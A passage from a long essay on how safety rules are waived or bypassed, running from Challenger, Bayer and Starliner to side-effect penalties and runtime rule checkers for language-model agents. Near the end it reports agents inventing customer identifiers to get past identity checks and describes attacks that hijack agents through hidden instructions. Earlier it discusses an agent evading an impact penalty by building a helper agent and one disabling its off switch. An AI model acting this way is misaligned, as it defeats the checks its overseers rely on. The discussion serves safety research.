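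- the panel that reviewed the change, the date of its review (18 May 2007) and the number of the change request.

The annex also explains why approaches to the main landing site in Florida had no such limits. NASA had decided to accept the highest public risk there, partly because changing how the shuttle returned could have endangered the crew. A reader who disagrees can see which judgement to dispute. The exception applied to only one flight, so anyone who wanted it again had to repeat the process.

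Renewal protects people only if somebody looks at the problem afresh each time. Before the Challenger accident, managers renewed a waiver six times.

### Challenger's booster seals

Each of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters was made of segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring behind it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* notes that from December 1982 NASA classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and that their failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew.

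After flight 51-B in spring 1985, inspectors found that the primary ring in one booster's nozzle joint had failed to seal and that gas had eroded the secondary ring. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on the next flight, 51-F, and all later ones. This formally barred each flight until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row.

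The Rogers Commission examined the written reason for letting 51-F fly, which was that a pressure test before launch confirmed that the secondary ring was seated. This argument treated the ring as a backup, although the Criticality 1 label meant that nobody should count on having one. A ground test also could not show how the ring would behave when hot gas reached it in flight. The same record lists the constraint as closed on 18 December 1985, before NASA had flown a redesigned joint.

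The constraint was justified, and engineers said so at the time. In *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*, Boisjoly (1985) warned the head of engineering at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, that the damage on 51-B had "drastically changed" the case for continuing to fly. He thought it was a "jump ball" whether a field joint, which connected two segments of the booster, would hold if the same thing happened there. Six months later, a field joint leaked on Challenger and all seven people aboard died.

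Cold made the rubber O-rings slower to seal. The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company withdrew it. *Power to Explore*, the Marshall center's official history, reports that company executives and Marshall project managers rejected the engineers' calls for a delay.

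By then the managers had seen six safe flights since the first waiver, which may have looked like evidence that the waivers were sound. But that record was also compatible with a risk that nobody would have knowingly accepted. If each flight had a one-in-ten chance of a disastrous leak, the chance of six safe flights in a row would still have been 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent.

### Concealed or normal?

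The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol managers failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and later treated it as an acceptable risk. It also found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers. No system required every level of management to consider them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* summarises. She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, including those for waivers. After each flight with damaged seals, engineers analysed the damage, found reasons to think it limited, and accepted it. They then compared the next case with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design, which allowed no erosion of the rings. Vaughan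 called this gradual process the "normalization of deviance".

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the main fault was that senior officials did not know, better reporting would have helped. If Vaughan is right, reporting might not have been enough, because an official who heard the usual justification for a sixth time could have found it as routine as Mulloy did. Her account fits the long paper trail better, but it doesn't explain away the Commission's finding about who was left uninformed. Both accounts suggest that the waivers were weak because the same manager could impose a constraint and lift it without having to persuade anyone who had not already accepted the earlier damage.

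### A bypassed interlock in West Virginia

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, described a less formal case in its 2011 report on an explosion at Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia. On 28 August 2008, a vessel called a residue treater burst while workers were restarting a pesticide unit, killing two employees.

The treater destroyed leftover methomyl, a pesticide that gives off heat as it breaks down. Methomyl decomposes about as fast as it arrives in hot, clean solvent, but in cool solvent it accumulates and can then react all at once. An interlock therefore kept methomyl out of the treater until workers had filled it with solvent and heated the solvent to a minimum temperature.

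But the vessel's heater had trouble reaching that temperature, so operators routinely bypassed the interlock during start-up and let the reaction supply the missing heat. On the night of the accident they did so again, this time without first filling the vessel with clean solvent. Methomyl built up, the reaction ran out of control and the vessel exploded.

The Board named the deliberate bypass as a principal cause. It also found that the company had restarted the unit too early, under pressure to resume production, before finishing equipment checks and training operators on a new control system.

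The interlock was right for the situation, and its reading showed at the time that the vessel was not ready. But following it was more than inconvenient, because the operators had to start the unit with a weak heater. A formal waiver request would have required someone to write down that the plant could not meet its own safety condition, and an engineer who read it might have replaced the heater. By using the bypass, the operators could start the unit without alerting anyone who could fix the heater.

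### Starliner's approach to the station

In June 2024 Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew the first crewed test of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing built for NASA. As they neared the International Space Station, several of the capsule's small steering thrusters shut down.

In the USS Constitution Museum's recorded interview *Nasa Astronaut Sunita L. (Suni) Williams*, Williams says of her Starliner flight, "We violated some flight rules." The rules required the capsule to be able to lose two more thrusters and still fly, and it no longer met that condition in, she thinks, two directions of movement. The flight director was in charge as long as the radio worked, so the ground team and the crew shared the decision to continue.

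When the capsule was about 265 metres from the station, mission control told Wilmore to fly it manually, because the automatic system would have responded to the lost thrusters by moving the capsule away. He held position outside the 200-metre zone around the station while controllers fired the failed thrusters one at a time and the crew reported whether they could hear each one. After these tests, four of the five thrusters worked again.

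Controllers had data that the cockpit displays did not show, including pressures inside the thrusters. They could tell from these that the thrusters were at fault and not the automatic control, which the crew had begun to distrust. The software stopped using any thruster that produced less than half its proper thrust, so controllers changed it during the approach to keep weak ones in use. The crew then returned the capsule to automatic control. If they lost radio contact, they planned to fly to 10 metres, stop, and back out unless they could control the capsule well enough to dock.

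Backing away earlier would not clearly have been safer, because the crew would have needed the same unreliable thrusters to return to Earth. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, NASA's investigators later found that retreating for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have worsened the thruster trouble and increased the risk to the astronauts' lives. NASA's administrator, Isaacman (2026), told staff in *Message from Jared Isaacman* that "flight rules were appropriately challenged".

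"Challenged" is softer than Williams's "violated", but the two accounts are consistent. Neither mentions a formal waiver. The flight director may not have needed one if Starliner's rules gave the same kind of standing authority as Apollo's.

The rule was generally sound but wrong for this situation, because whoever wrote it had presumably assumed that retreating was safer. The people involved could work that out at the time without knowing why the thrusters had failed. They could not know that the recovered thrusters would keep working close to the station, so the successful docking does not by itself prove that the risk was small. Better evidence for their decision is that every alternative depended on the same thrusters.

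People set aside other written constraints on the same mission, with much less justification:

| Constraint | What people did | What NASA concluded in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thrusters should operate only in conditions for which tests have qualified them | NASA accepted the risk before launch, although tests had shown that heat could exceed the limits | The decision misrepresented how serious the risk was |
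| Starliner must be able to survive two more thruster failures near the station | Crew and controllers continued after testing the thrusters | The decision was appropriate |
| An unexpected loss of control, or damage above $2 million, is a "Type A mishap" | NASA did not declare one | NASA should have, and concern for the programme's reputation influenced the decision |

SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) adds that the propulsion system had never met the requirement to tolerate two failures for the burn that brings the capsule home. The flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

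NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel argued that promptly declaring a mishap would have clarified who had authority over the crew's return. Instead, managers and engineers spent the summer in meetings that one participant called "the ugliest environment that I've been in". NASA brought Starliner home empty in September 2024. A thruster on the crew module failed on the way down, leaving one direction of control with no remaining backup. NASA published the investigation in February 2026. Astronauts will not fly on Starliner again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

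The controllers made a better decision in the few hours of the approach to the station than the managers who had accepted the thruster risk over years. During the approach, the controllers were testing the equipment whose failure had put them outside the rule. The managers had more time for tests before launch, but they also had a schedule to meet. Their programme had made more than thirty launch attempts, and witnesses told investigators that managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner flew.

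### Rules as limits and rules as starting points

In *Working to Rule, or Working Safely?* (2013), Andrew Hale and David Borys reviewed the safety research and found two opposing views on how much freedom people should have to depart from rules.

On the first view, rules limit choice by setting out the safe way to do a job, which experts work out in advance. Workers follow the rules, and managers treat violations as bad behaviour to suppress. On the second view, no rule-writer can foresee every situation, so skilled workers use rules as a starting point and constantly adapt them, and doing this well is a large part of their competence.

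Challenger and the Bayer explosion support the first view. In both, the people who departed from the rule had done so before without harm, and that experience misled them. A rule can preserve knowledge about an event so rare that most workers will never see it, and a worker's own history of safe shortcuts is weak evidence about such an event. Rules also help people who are new, tired or rushed, and let colleagues predict each other's actions.

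Evidence for the second view comes from both emergencies and ordinary work. When fire engulfed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, many of the men who died had followed the emergency procedure and gathered in the accommodation block. Many of the survivors had ignored the procedure and escaped to the sea. Hale and Borys cite a survey of Dutch railway workers in which 95 per cent thought they could never finish their work on time if they kept to all the rules, which, if true, means that trains were running only because staff broke rules every day.

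Neither accident investigations nor remembered successes show how often breaking a rule is safe. Investigators look for violations after an accident and usually find some, but if the same violations are common on days when nothing goes wrong, finding them proves little about the cause. Most successful adaptations leave no record, and the adaptations people remember, like Starliner's docking, are the ones that worked. A researcher would need to compare accident rates for the same task when people follow the rule and when they break it, but few workplaces record violations well enough for that.

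Hale and Borys therefore propose managing exceptions openly. The people who use a rule should help to write it, and everyone should know who may approve a departure from it and how to ask. Supervisors should discuss departures with workers, and the organisation should use those departures to revise the rule. If a rule needs frequent exceptions, then probably either the rule is wrong or, as at Bayer, the equipment is.

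This would have exposed the Bayer bypass, but Challenger's waivers were already on paper. Openness helps only if someone outside the group reads the record and counts the waivers. A computer could easily enforce a rule that the third waiver of the same constraint must go to a higher authority, with fresh evidence, but that authority would still have to decide whether to grant it.

### Could a machine hold the power of waiver?

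A machine with the power to set rules aside would need information about each rule's purpose. Starliner's automatic system could detect that thrusters had fallen below half thrust, and it was programmed to respond by shutting them off and moving away. It could not assess whether moving away was more dangerous than docking. To do so, it would have needed to predict the consequences of both obeying and breaking the rule, using a model that was still accurate after the equipment had failed in an unfamiliar way.

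An autonomous system would also need grounds for trusting its own information. Wilmore and Williams could ask whether the automation was causing the trouble, and controllers could answer from separate data. A machine that checks its judgement using the same faulty sensors that caused its error has no such independent check.

A machine would then have to limit its own exception, as the crew did with their plan to stop at 10 metres, and leave a record that others could review. The hardest requirement is independence, because a planner would request a waiver exactly when a rule blocked its goal. Mulloy was in a similar position, since he was responsible for both the boosters' safety and their readiness to fly. A separate program could judge the requests, but its designers would have to show that its decisions were better than following the rule it could override.

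That is difficult to show, which is largely why designers have kept the power to override constraints for people. An engineer can calculate how often a simple trip will fail, or prove that railway software never moves points under a train. If another program can cancel the trip based on its own reasoning, the calculation must include every error in that reasoning. A program also cannot be held responsible at an inquiry afterwards.

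Denying an autonomous system the power to set constraints aside is a problem when people cannot respond in time. Designers have reduced this problem by approving particular exceptions in advance, such as the alternatives in Remote Agent's compatibilities or the preferences in PDDL, which a plan can violate for a penalty. These exceptions cover only situations that someone foresaw. Starliner's controllers handled an unforeseen situation by dividing the work between themselves and the automatic system. They decided that the thrust limit was wrong for that day and changed it, then let the system fly the capsule under the new limit.

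## Why do some safety constraints resist formal statement?

Starliner's rule on spare thrusters seems to have rested on an unwritten assumption that a capsule in trouble could safely retreat. Careful authors often leave out cases where such an assumption fails. Logicians, legal philosophers and researchers who watch people at work have tried to explain why. They give different explanations, so they propose different remedies.

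### Conditions that nobody listed

In *Circumscription*, McCarthy illustrates the "qualification problem" with crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of further conditions, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply.

Some safety constraints resist formal statement because no list of exceptions could include every fault that would make a plan fail. For example, a plan to close a camera cover and then fire the thrusters works only if the motor has power, the hinge is free of ice and the latch did not bend during launch.

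Some conditions can also change after a check. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, notes that drivers don't look for a potato in the tail pipe before starting a car. Even a driver who looked could not be sure the pipe stayed clear while she walked to her seat.

McCarthy's answer is to let a program assume that it knows of every obstacle until it learns otherwise. He calls this circumscription. Let *A*(*P*) be the known facts about a property *P*. For any other property Φ, the program may reason as follows:

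if *A*(Φ) is true, and everything that has Φ also has *P*, then everything that has *P* also has Φ.

Suppose *P* means "prevents the cover from closing", and the only known fact is that ice on the hinge does so. Let Φ mean "is the ice on the hinge". Both conditions hold, so the program concludes that the ice is the only obstacle and plans to melt it. If a sensor then reveals a bent latch, *A* contains a second obstacle, Φ no longer fits the facts, and the program must drop its conclusion. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because adding facts never invalidates a conclusion that already follows.

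PDDL uses a simpler assumption of the same kind, that any unlisted fact is false. Such defaults let a planner act without an endless list of conditions, but they don't supply a condition that has been left out. McCarthy writes that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles, where by convention the author has mentioned everything relevant, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture".

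The designers' choice of conjecture affects safety. Wrongly assuming that the cover is already closed can ruin the lens, while wrongly assuming that it will close only causes a delay, provided the executive checks the cover before firing.

Thielscher found a further problem with simply assuming as few obstacles as possible. Suppose someone puts a potato in a car's tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. We would expect the engine not to start, but a program could assume that the potato failed to go in for some unexplained reason and predict that the engine will start. Each account contains one abnormal failure, so a program that only counts failures rates them equally. A planner that reasoned this way could overlook damage by assuming that its own harmful action had failed.

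His solution is to assume that obstacles are absent at the start but let actions create them. The program then predicts that the potato will go in and block the pipe. He also allows for "miraculous" failures, which still happen after the program has ruled out every cause listed in it.

### Effects that nobody listed

The "ramification problem" concerns an action's indirect effects. Firing a thruster opens a valve, which releases exhaust, which may dirty a lens. A modeller who listed all the indirect effects of each action would have to revise every action whenever the spacecraft gained a part.

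One alternative is to state general laws and let the program derive the indirect effects. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, argue that laws about what is always true do not contain enough information for this. For example, "the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is closed" does not specify that the switch controls the lamp and not the reverse. Thielscher therefore writes causal rules, which for the camera might include:

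```
exhaust causes dirty-lens if cover-open
```

Like an `always` constraint in PDDL 3, this rule also covers any exhaust-producing action that a colleague adds later.

The order and timing of effects also matter. Thielscher's *Reasoning About Actions* describes a circuit in which closing one switch lights a lamp and powers a relay, which then opens a second switch and puts the lamp out. A detector beside the lamp stays on permanently once it registers light, but it may or may not register the brief flash.

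The lamp is off before the action and off when the circuit settles. Reasoning from only those two states leads to the wrong conclusion that the detector must still be off. Mars Polar Lander's probable fault was similar, since a brief signal from the unfolding legs left a lasting record of a touchdown.

Programs can avoid this error by deriving effects one at a time, but then the order matters. In another of Thielscher's examples, a bowl of soup sits on a table whose two sides rise at the same time. A program that computes one side's new position first may infer that the table tilted and the soup spilled. He prevents this by deriving all instantaneous effects before any delayed ones. Even so, the program can follow only the causal links that somebody has written down.

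### Penalising damage that nobody named

Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` and `restore` require a user to name what the planner should protect. Some machine-learning researchers have tried to avoid that requirement by penalising an agent for reducing what is possible afterwards, whatever the damage.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare the state *s* after an action with a baseline state *b*, which would have resulted without it. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*; *y*) is 1 if the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, and 0 if it can't. With |*S*| possible states, the penalty is

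*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *y*. The agent then maximises its reward minus β times *d*, and the designer chooses the weight β.

Suppose a model of the spacecraft records only whether the lens is clean and whether the cover is open, which gives four states. The lens starts clean, the cover starts open, and nothing on board can clean the lens. If the agent fires the thrusters while the cover is open, it can never return to the two clean-lens states, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it closes the cover first, all four states remain reachable and the penalty is zero. The penalty gives the agent a reason to close the cover, although nobody wrote a rule about it.

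The penalty depends on what the model contains. If the modeller leaves out the lens, the penalty for dirtying it is zero. If the modeller adds whether the propellant tank is full, the model has eight states, and even a harmless firing has a penalty of 0.25 because the agent can't refill the tank. The penalty for the careless firing is still 0.5. The measure therefore penalizes the use of propellant that the mission meant to use, a version of the resource problem that Weld and Etzioni left open.

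The choice of baseline is also a problem. Suppose an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. But this gives the agent no reason to repair its own harm. If it has opened a door and the wind is about to knock over a vase, the new baseline already includes the open door, so the agent isn't penalized for leaving it open.

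Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be how well it could do at goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal. If ∅ means doing nothing, the basic penalty is

Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that becomes much more capable, for instance by disabling its off switch, may also be dangerous.

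This causes a problem when the cover jams. Let the other goals be taking a good picture and keeping contact with Earth:

| | Picture | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fire with the cover open | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Firing incurs a penalty of 0.8 for the lost picture and 0.6 for the improved contact, 1.4 in total, while doing nothing is never penalized. Unless the reward for its task is large enough, the agent will choose not to fire, which keeps the lens clean but loses the spacecraft, as happened with the interlock.

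*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a method that penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to achieve an extra goal. The test used a game whose patterns are easy to destroy by accident. With a single randomly generated extra goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. But critics have pointed out that an agent could evade the penalty by building a second agent that gathers power while the first agent's measured abilities stay the same.

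As of 2026, most published tests of these measures still use grid worlds and simple games. Some theorists now treat the penalty as one part of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives in order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, an extended version of Turner's measure, and the task itself. This ranking prevents a large task reward from outweighing the penalty, but someone still has to choose the goals by which to measure the agent's impact.

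### Words with a disputed edge

Even if engineers knew every relevant condition and effect, they would still have to describe them. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argues that a general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones, which somebody has to decide because logic alone can't settle them.

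Hart later called this feature "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argues that people should not even want a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, so they can't have decided what they want in each one. Those who banned cars chose quiet over driving, but they may never have considered a child's electric toy car.

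Engineers usually deal with a disputed word by replacing it with a measurement. They might count the camera cover as closed if its hinge is within one degree of the shut position. A half-open cover would then clearly not count as closed, but a cracked cover in the right position would pass the test and let exhaust through.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, gives an example in which the measurement could be perfect. A law forbids sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake.

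In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) considers the ban on sleeping in a station a better example than the ban on vehicles in a park, because sleep is a physiological state. A medical monitor could detect it, but would flag the sleeping passenger and clear the man with the blanket, who is still awake. A more accurate monitor would give the same result, because the law's purpose was to stop people from using the station as a bedroom, and the monitor doesn't measure that. A ban on blankets would come closer to that purpose, but would also catch a traveller who was merely cold.

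Fuller asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would stop veterans from mounting a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. He concluded that nobody can apply a rule without considering its purpose. Schauer answers that the example is puzzling only because a truck is a vehicle. If the veterans had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Words therefore have some meaning apart from what their author intended, and specialists can give their own terms a plain meaning, as the Shuttle's rules did for "thunderstorm cloud".

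Schauer's argument shows why a precise rule can work, but not that it will give good results. Hart accepts that fixing a word's meaning brings certainty, but warns that it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark". He thinks the risk is small where one fact nearly always outweighs the others. A rule against killing works because its exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly easy to identify. "Take reasonable care" is harder to replace with a list of actions, because the right precautions depend on what people would have to sacrifice for them. A driver who stops to look for traffic usually gives up very little, but the delay could be serious if he is taking a dying man to hospital.

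### When a rule repays the work

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, such as "take reasonable care", whose requirements someone works out in each case. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

Let *W* be the cost of writing a rule, *r* the cost of applying it once, and *s* the cost of deciding one case under a standard. Over *n* cases the rule is cheaper if

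*W* + *nr* < *ns*, or *n* > *W*/(*s* − *r*).

Suppose a rule takes 200 hours to write and half an hour to apply to each case, while deciding each case under a standard takes five hours. The rule takes less time in total once there are at least 45 cases. For 60 similar cases, it takes 230 hours, compared with 300 for the standard. But if the 60 cases are of ten different kinds, each needing its own rule, the rules take 2,030 hours and the standard still takes 300.

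This calculation leaves out mistakes and urgency. In an Apollo emergency, for example, a hurried decision could have killed astronauts. That makes *s* very large, so a rule can be worthwhile even for a rare case. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply when they can cheaply find out beforehand what the law requires. The same applies to an unattended machine, which may have no operator to query.

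Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how detailed it is. Both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. If a simple rule blocks many harmless actions, the remedy may be a more detailed rule rather than a return to case-by-case judgement.

Organisations can also start with a standard and write rules as they gain experience. Hart notes that when courts treat earlier decisions as precedents, those decisions gradually specify what "reasonable care" requires. Mission teams can similarly write rules after each flight, but they have to handle the first cases without one.

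### Plans as guides to action

Kaplow treats applying a rule as a small step whose cost is known. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman questions whether anyone can specify that step beforehand. She argues that the meaning of an instruction depends on the situation in which someone follows it, and she calls providing for that meaning in advance an "intractable problem".

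Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system could detect button presses and other changes in the machine, but not users' discussions of what they thought an instruction meant. When users misunderstood a step, the system could wrongly register their actions as progress through its plan.

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman compares a plan to a map, which doesn't control where a traveller goes. *Planer og situert handling* (Svein, 2023) quotes the statement that "it is wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions". Suchman did not reject planning. In a reprint of the book, the editors explain that she saw plans as resources that people use while they act.

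Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defend the view that a program can act intelligently by manipulating symbols, including plans and descriptions of the world. They reply to researchers, some of whom held that such descriptions play no part in fast, everyday action. Vera and Simon point to symbolic programs that already coped with changing surroundings under time pressure, and argue that the supposed alternatives use symbols too.

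Evidence from later spacecraft supports part of each position. Remote Agent and Perseverance's planner used explicit symbols and still adapted to delays, partly because their designers left start times open. Their success does not refute Suchman's point about meaning, because engineers had already decided what each reading meant.

Her argument also applies more to procedures than to prohibitions, because an unexpected event can make a list of steps useless. But someone obeying a prohibition on firing with the cover open must still recognise when the cover is open.

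### Three different obstacles

Even after someone has thought of a condition, three obstacles can prevent a machine from applying it. Each needs a different remedy, though people often describe all three as a lack of precision.

| Obstacle | Example from the camera | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The machine can't sense the condition | Engineers agree how thick a film of dirt ruins a picture, but no instrument on board measures it | A new sensor, or a stricter limit on something measurable |
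| People can't define the condition | Scientists disagree about which pictures are "good enough" | Agreement on what the pictures are for, or a named person who decides |
| The condition conflicts with another | With the cover jammed, the spacecraft can't both keep its lens clean and keep contact with Earth | An order of priority, a penalty for each violation, or a change to the mission or equipment |

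An engineer can distinguish sensing problems, inadequate definitions and conflicting conditions by imagining that experts have perfect measurements. If the experts would then agree on whether the condition holds, the definition is good enough and the difficulty was sensing. If they would still disagree, the condition needs a better definition. If they would agree that two conditions apply and that no available action satisfies both, the conditions conflict.

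The Shuttle's landing rules used surface visibility as a substitute for the pilots' view to get around a sensing problem. The phrase "a reasonable chance of success" was mainly a problem of definition, because even perfect weather data would not have shown how much risk was reasonable.

The obstacle at Bayer's plant was that the minimum solvent temperature conflicted with the need to start the unit with a weak heater. A better thermometer or a more exact limit would not have prevented the bypass.

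## Do written constraints work for agents built on language models?

Bayer's interlock guarded a single vessel, and its designers knew what the vessel was for. A language-model agent has no fixed job, and may summarise emails in the morning and repair a database in the afternoon. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as run a shell command or send a message.

An action can be right for one task and harmful in another. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of an agent that can send money. It should do so if the user has asked it to refund someone, but a payment is theft if the user has asked only for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow both payments or forbid both.

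The agent's developers also have no domain model that lists the effects of its actions. Remote Agent's engineers could write down what the ion engine needed and how much power it used. But a shell command can start almost any program, and the effect of an email depends on its reader. By contrast, the language model that planned two of Perseverance's drives wrote in the rover's own command language, and engineers could test those commands in a simulator.

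### Rules that check one action

Some developers have responded with something close to an interlock in software. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for rules that a program applies while the agent works. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. This one is for a household robot:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger
    pour
check
    !is_into_wettable_object
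enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the robot is about to pour something, the program checks whether the target is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. A laptop is not on the list, so the robot stops. Other rules make the program request the user's permission, substitute a different action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

Because the list contains permitted targets, the rule also protects objects nobody thought of. But it doesn't restrict what the robot pours, so it would allow bleach on a houseplant.

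Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programming agent | 750 risky instructions in 25 categories | The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run |
| Household robot | 250 hazardous tasks in ten categories | The robot carried out none of them; without rules, it carried out up to 79 per cent in a category |
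| Self-driving software | Eight situations in which it had broken traffic law | It obeyed the law in all eight |

The rules flagged 79 per cent of the programs, although the paper reports over 90 per cent. The difference seems to come from two categories in which the agent never wrote the flaw it was told to write. Without those categories, the share is 91 per cent.

The researchers examined the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, a false-alarm share of 17 per cent. Every instruction in this test was meant to be risky, so the figure doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming. The robot test included safe tasks, so it gives a better idea of how much the rules hinder an agent. The robot completed 58.6 per cent of the safe tasks without the rules and 54.3 per cent with them. Each check took a few milliseconds.

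The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results are good evidence that a rule can stop a hazard somebody has listed, but they provide little evidence about other hazards.

The researchers also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules, which caught 87 per cent of the risky code. For the robot, the paper says the rules stopped 96 per cent of hazardous cases, but it also gives a recall of 71 per cent. Recall normally means the share of hazardous cases stopped, so the lower figure may be the right one. Some of the model's rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the files named in its examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned pouring altogether and one that made a car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

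### Rules about the order of actions

Many workplace rules concern the sequence of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to enforce such rules. It records every tool call. Before the agent makes another, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, the language model has to produce a different call. The researchers proved that every call the system allows complies with the rules.

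They tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in customer service:

| Model and tasks | Kept to the rules, without and with Agent-C | Also completed the task, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 92%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |

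In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated customer pressed the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in five without Agent-C and in none with it. The researchers also encoded the policies in AgentSpec and tested them with smaller models, which followed the rules in 65 to 86 per cent of ordinary tasks.

A score of 100 per cent means that the agent kept to the rules as the researchers had encoded them. Under the shop's policy, for instance, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formal version is:

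```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The two bars mean "or". The second line tests only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card", not whether the card exists or who owns it. The shop's software may check those things separately.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) got much worse results on the same kind of task in *The Verifier Tax*. They used two small models, and the checker was the same model with a different prompt, not a logic solver. The checker intercepted up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, the agents succeeded at most 21 per cent of the time, and they often invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check.

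Part of this failure came from the design, since after three rejections the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway. The contrast with Agent-C suggests that blocking hinders the agent little if the model can find a permitted route, and a great deal if it can't.

### Rules written for a single task

Sapien, from researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts, deals with the payment problem by having a language model write a new policy for every request. The model sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It writes the policy before the agent opens any emails or web pages, so instructions that an attacker has hidden there can't influence the policy. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first. The agent may then pay only Acme, and only an amount on the list.

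Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent, then looked for any sequence of permitted actions that would achieve the attacker's aim. They compared Sapien with a plain list of permitted tools:

| Test | Attacks blocked by the list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| 97 short tasks, 949 attacks | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| 108 long tasks, 212 attacks | 32% | 65% |

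The attacks on the long tasks were harder to block because they used tools that the tasks needed. Agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than unrestricted agents did, and nearly as many of the long ones. With Sapien, a long task took 679 seconds on average instead of 548, mainly because writing the policy took time.

Some of the tasks were lost because of details that the policy's author could not see. One policy named the hotel "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". On the short tasks, only 17 of 54 blocked calls were followed by a permitted one.

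More than four fifths of the attacks that got through depended on meaning, usually the content of a message or file. Python code can check an email's recipient but not whether the text is a fair summary of a document. Sapien can ask another language model to judge that, but an attacker may be able to fool that model, so the researchers counted such checks as useless. The difficulty is defining a fair summary, and better sensors would not help with that because the program can already read every word of the email.

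Some tools are also easier to constrain with written rules than others. A rule can limit the recipient and amount in a payment tool, but it is much harder to tell what a tool that runs any Python program will do. Vague requests cause a similar problem, since "handle my inbox" leads to a policy that permits almost anything that managing an inbox might require.

### Formulas that parse and formulas that are right

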